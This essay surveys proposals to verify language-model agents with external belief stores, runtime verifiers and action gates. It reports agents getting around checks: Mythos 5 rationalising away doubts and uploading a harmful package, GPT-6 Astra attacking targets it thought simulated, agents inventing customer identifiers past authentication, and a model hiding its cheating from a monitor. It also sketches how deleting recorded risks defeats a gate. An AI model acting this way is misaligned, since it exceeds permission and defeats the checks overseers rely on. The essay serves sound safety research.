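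A model's suspicion that it is being tested can lead to the same actions as the belief under investigation. A model that spares the maintainer because it thinks someone is grading it behaves just like one that believes the maintainer is real and wants to avoid harm. Believing that the environment is simulated can instead lead a model to attack, because the attack seems harmless. In AISI's exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the replies it received were fabricated, which was true. Its attacks are therefore poor evidence of what it would do to people it believed to be real. They are better evidence about permission, because the outsiders were off limits whether or not they existed.

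## Language-model agents with a written record of beliefs

Investigators of the 2026 incidents had to infer what a model believed, because the agents had no belief base to inspect. Some researchers want to give language-model agents one. The network would write its beliefs to an external store, and a program much smaller than the network would read the store and decide which actions go ahead. Engineers would verify that program but not the network.

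### Why the model itself is out of reach

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing from about 100,000 at each step, so a text of 1,000 tokens can turn out in 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, ways. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, gives this branching as the reason nobody can exhaustively model check an open-ended agent. The verified systems in the survey handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in the package incident.

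The set of possible 1,000-token texts corresponds to about 16,600 yes-or-no variables, compared with the 400 or so that symbolic model checkers have managed for circuits. A checker can still handle an enormous set if the set has a short description, as "all texts of 1,000 tokens" does. But it would also need an equally short description of the texts that lead the model to do something dangerous, and which texts those are depends on the weights of the whole network.

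A language model gives every token a nonzero probability. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, random sampling can therefore produce almost any text, including a run in which a normally careful agent uploads a harmful package. The claim "the agent never uploads a harmful package" is then false for practically every model. Even with a faster checker, engineers could at best prove that an upload is very improbable.

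The checker would also have no specific place to look for the belief. According to *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the features for belief, intent, truthfulness and instruction-following overlap in a model's activations, so the same sentence can accompany different hidden intents. Probes detect some of this information, but no line of code reads it as a belief.

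### Joining a language model to a belief base

AJPF, the checker for BDI programs, replaces a real road with random input. Engineers can treat a language model the same way, by assuming it may write anything and checking only the program around it. AgentVerify, a system in Dantas and colleagues' survey, places the model inside a finite-state machine as a component that can give any answer. The 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts can then be grouped by the few distinctions the program makes, such as whether the model has proposed an upload.

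Such a proof remains valid when the model changes, which matters because vendors update their models on their own schedule. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) makes this point about military users, who can control only the interface between the agent and the systems it acts on.

*Let Me Talk to You!* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) describes ChatBDI, in which the language model has a small role, translating between English and the messages that agents exchange. The agents are ordinary programs in the BDI language Jason. Suppose a user types that there is a bid of 255 euros for a flight from Paris to Athens. ChatBDI finds the closest entry in the agent's vocabulary, classifies the sentence as a statement or a question, and fills in the details. If it is a statement, the agent adds it to its belief base. If no entry is close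 enough, ChatBDI replies that it did not understand.

Gatti and colleagues tested the translation on sentences from ten areas, using several small models that run on a laptop. On average, ChatBDI found the right entry 83% of the time, the right type of message 64% of the time, and the exact content 25% of the time. It got both type and content right in 17.5% of cases. Some of the errors were only in capitalization or quotation marks, and larger models would presumably do better. But if the translator turns a warning into a question, the warning never enters the belief base, and a proof about the agent's program cannot reveal this.

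Gatti and colleagues did not prove anything about the agents. An engineer still could, because the agents' beliefs and plans remain an ordinary program, but the proof would also have to cover the plans that ChatBDI adds while the agents are running.

In *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026), the language model extracts beliefs from a question, formulates a goal, writes a plan and carries it out. It stores concrete beliefs as names with values, and most steps of a plan end with a condition such as "the belief *final_answer* is known". A simple program tests the condition by looking up the name.

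Lawton and colleagues stress that this test cannot be hallucinated, but the entry it checks can be. In their example, the model must work out how long the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would take to run to the Moon at his record pace. If the model looked up the speed of light and stored it as the pace, the test would still pass. In the printed example, the model also stores the distance and the runner's speed under the same name, *target_entity*, so a test for that name could not show which of the two was known.

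The agent, using a model with 8 billion parameters, correctly answered 5 of 53 questions from the easiest level of GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. It answered 7 when it could refine its plans over several rounds. Lawton and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to unreliable web searches and poor use of tools.

### A runtime verifier for conversations

Runtime verification checks a single run as it happens, so the number of other possible runs does not matter. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to conversations, where a language model may keep relying on a claim that someone has since withdrawn.

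The verifier consists mainly of a language model, called the Interpreter, and an ordinary program. The Interpreter assigns each utterance to one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesising, undermining or revising. The program then updates a map that records what each claim depends on and whether it still stands. Before the agent makes a new statement, the program looks up the corresponding claim and follows its links. It accepts the statement if that claim and everything it depends on still stand.

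In one scenario, a team chooses a shared-editing tool based on three assumptions, one of which later turns out to be wrong. The verifier should flag the choice of tool but not the team's decision about access rights, which did not depend on that assumption.

He and colleagues prove that the program accepts a statement if and only if its whole recorded chain of support still stands. They also prove that a query about a withdrawn claim returns exactly the claims recorded as depending on it, directly or indirectly. Both checks take time at most proportional to the size of the map, and neither uses a language model. In tests with up to 2,000 turns, a query about a withdrawn claim took less than a microsecond.

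They also used the map to help models answer questions about facts that had changed. In the table, GPT-4o answers either from passages found by a search or from the map's current claims.

| Task | Search | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Re-evaluate a conclusion after each edit to the facts: first two answers both correct | 50.8% | 62.8% |
| Same task: all seven answers correct | 24.2% | 34.8% |
| Find the current value of a fact in a long list with many replacements | 95.0% | 97.8% |
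| Same list, but the answer requires linking several facts | 13.0% | 73.8% |

For these results, the program received the updates in structured form. When the Interpreter extracted them from raw text instead, scores on the first task changed by little more than two percentage points. The benefit was smaller on long, open-ended conversations. The map helped when someone had later revised a relevant premise (a score of 0.249 versus 0.202) but not when every premise remained valid (0.347 versus 0.353).

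The proofs are about the map, so their usefulness depends on the Interpreter's accuracy. On the benchmark with edited facts, it recorded 4,355 of the 4,361 relevant withdrawals. Ordinary conversation was much harder. He and colleagues wrote a 13-turn discussion in which three engineers trace a fault. The best Interpreter, Claude Sonnet 4, identified exactly the right operations in 63% of turns. On the four turns that changed a claim's status or introduced a new possibility, its rate was only 30%. Four turns are a tiny sample, and newer models may do better, but errors matter most on those turns. If the Interpreter misses a withdrawal, the map still shows the old claim as valid, and the program accepts anything that depends on it.

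A false statement can also pass the check. Mythos 5's prompt included the claim that it had no internet access. As long as that claim remained in the map, the verifier would probably have accepted "the registry is simulated" as well supported. It would have rejected the statement only if the Interpreter had recorded the genuine certificates as evidence against the prompt's claim.

### A gate that refuses recorded risks

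Suppose an agent's language model writes the entries in the store and proposes actions, and every action must pass through a gate.

```
1. wait until the model proposes an action
2. block all changes to the store
3. if the store says the action is risky:  refuse it
   otherwise:                              carry it out
4. allow changes again
```

An engineer can prove by induction on the number of proposals that the gate never carries out an action while the store records it as risky. Before the first proposal, the gate has carried out nothing, so the property holds. Suppose it has held for the first n proposals. If the store records the next action as risky, the gate blocks it; otherwise, the gate carries it out. The property holds in both cases, so it holds after n + 1 proposals. The proof does not depend on how the model chose the action, so it covers all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ texts. *Provably Secure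 Agent Guardrail* (2026) uses the same kind of induction to show that a guard keeps an agent out of unauthorised states.

Step 2 is necessary because another process could otherwise add a warning after the gate's check but before the action. The faulty cruise control failed similarly when it acted on an outdated note. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents that share a memory, where one agent's half-finished note can trigger another's irreversible action. Its system takes account of beliefs still being processed before it allows such an action.

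The proof says nothing about what the model notices but does not write down:

| The network detects the risk | The store says "risky" | Gate | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | refuses | holds |
| yes | no | carries out the action | holds |
| no | yes (false alarm) | refuses | holds |
| no | no | carries out the action | holds |

To rule out the second row, the engineer would have to prove that the store records every risk the model detects. But the model detects risks in its activations, which have no labelled variable for the proof to refer to. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) has a similar limit. A computer has checked its proof that every step of an agent's run is safe, but the extension to beliefs is only a specification and relies on an additional axiom about the soundness of observations.

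This gap can be large even if the model records most of the risks it detects. Suppose it records each detected risk with 95% probability, independently of the others, and in one run proposes 20 actions that it has detected to be risky. The chance that it has recorded all 20 risks is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. In the other 64% of runs, the gate lets through at least one action that the model had detected to be risky, even though the gate works exactly as proved. The 95% figure would also be hard to measure, because engineers would first need a reliable way to tell what the model had detected.

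### Deleted entries and wrong names

If the model can also delete entries, it can get past the gate by rationalizing away a recorded belief and deleting it, much as Mythos 5 rationalized away its early doubts. With the gate in place, Mythos 5 could have recorded the upload as risky, received a refusal, decided that the registry was simulated, deleted the entry and uploaded the package, all without violating the property.

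A solver that checks the store for contradictions would not prevent this. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a system that translates an agent's stated beliefs into logic, finds the smallest set of statements that contradict each other, and prompts the agent to revise them. If "the registry is real" contradicts "the registry is simulated", the agent can restore consistency by deleting either one.

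A better remedy is to require evidence from outside the model. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes a memory in which text generated by the model does not count as evidence by default. If the gate accepted the deletion of an entry only with outside evidence, the engineer could prove the stronger property that once the store lists an action as risky, the gate will not carry it out until an outside source has supplied grounds for deleting that entry.

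*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, mentions a belief store whose updates and deletions provably satisfy standard postulates of rational belief change. A store can satisfy these postulates even if every belief in it is false.

The gate also has to recognise the action. If the store records uploading the package as risky and the model proposes to run a script that uploads it, a gate that compares only names lets the script run. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* rules this out by assuming that what the computer executes matches the structured description the guard has checked and has no side effects outside the formal model.

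That assumption is hard to justify if a language model writes the descriptions. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) warns that a formal model written this way can run without errors and still leave out a relevant participant or action. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which 96.1% of GPT-4o's formal descriptions of planning problems were well formed but only 24.8% were correct. The best specially trained model got 34.2% correct. These results are for older models.

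The engineer could reverse the rule, so that the gate carries out an action only if the store records it as *safe*. Dennis and colleagues proved this rule for the cruise control, and its advantage is that a missing entry leads to a refusal. After an accident, the investigator would also have an entry to examine. But the model would have to write "safe" to finish its task, and Mythos 5 would probably have done so. The entry should therefore come from a source other than the model, such as a person with authority over the target system.

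A rule based on probabilities, like the 1% threshold suggested for Mythos 5, needs further work. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2026) proves its conditions only for yes-or-no knowledge and leaves numerical beliefs to separate proofs. Its guard would suit long runs in one respect, because it reads the exact stored state instead of a summary. It would therefore still read a doubt that was lost in a compaction, as Mythos 5's admissions of doubt largely were.

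### What agents do after a refusal

An agent whose action is blocked may look for another way to reach its goal. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of two open-weight models that handled customer transactions under a monitor. The monitor blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Blocked agents often invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication check.

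Results are better when the system steers the model towards a permitted action. Agent-C, also in the survey, checks rules about the order of actions while the model is writing a command, and excludes continuations that would break them. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task completion score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on both points as very low, because it comes from one or two studies in narrow areas. They also note that runtime monitors generally provide guarantees only for the next action or a few actions ahead.

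Training an agent with the gate in place could teach it to record its beliefs less honestly. If the model records a risk, the gate blocks the action and the task may fail, so training would reward the model for leaving the risk out. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found a similar effect in 2025, when they penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but no longer wrote about it. Developers who want a truthful record should therefore avoid rewarding or punishing the model for what it writes there, which is difficult if blocked actions affect the reward.

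### Whether written beliefs explain what the agent does

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) are more optimistic about agents that store their beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences. Their main example is a simulated town whose inhabitants write down what they observe, draw conclusions and consult these notes before they act. An observer can read the notes and explain an inhabitant's behaviour by what it believes and wants, much as one would explain a person's. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this makes such agents easier to interpret and safer than agents whose goals exist only in a network's weights.

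The program puts the record's sentences into the language model's prompt, so they can influence the agent's actions. But they explain a particular action only if they did influence it and the record omits nothing important that the network relied on. Experiments on written reasoning have tested both conditions.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning influences its answer. They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake, then checked whether the final answer changed. It changed often on some tasks and hardly ever on others. Larger models tended to depend less on what they had written.

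Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested whether models leave out what influenced them. They added hints to the prompts, such as a remark that the user thought a particular wrong answer was correct. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' explanations almost never mentioned the hint. In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%.

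The 2026 investigations contain evidence both for and against the idea that an agent's written beliefs determine its actions. One inserted thought always stopped Anthropic's research model, which shows that a written sentence can be decisive. But the clarified summary that failed to stop Mythos 5 was in effect a belief store, and an observer who read only its statements about the maintainer would have predicted that the agent would stop. The summary also listed the attack as a next step, so the agent may have been following one written sentence and ignoring another.

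Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to solve the task. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor if the task is too hard to solve without writing out the steps. But fewer tasks now seem to require written steps. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and an OpenAI study from November links this ability closely to improvements in pretraining. Noticing that an upload could harm someone takes much less reasoning than solving a hard mathematical problem, so a capable model could probably do it without writing anything down.

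A missing entry is therefore weaker evidence that the agent didn't notice a risk than it would be in a BDI program. A driverless car with a belief base still has "occupied" recorded there when it disregards the risk, but a language model may disregard a risk without recording it, leaving the store just as it would be if the model hadn't noticed the risk.

The more reliably an agent records the risks it detects, the more strongly a missing entry suggests that it did not detect the risk. Suppose other evidence makes it 50% likely that the agent detected the risk, and the agent never records a risk it has not detected. If it records 95% of the risks it detects, a missing entry lowers the probability of detection to about 5%. If it records only 25%, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints, the probability falls only to about 43%.
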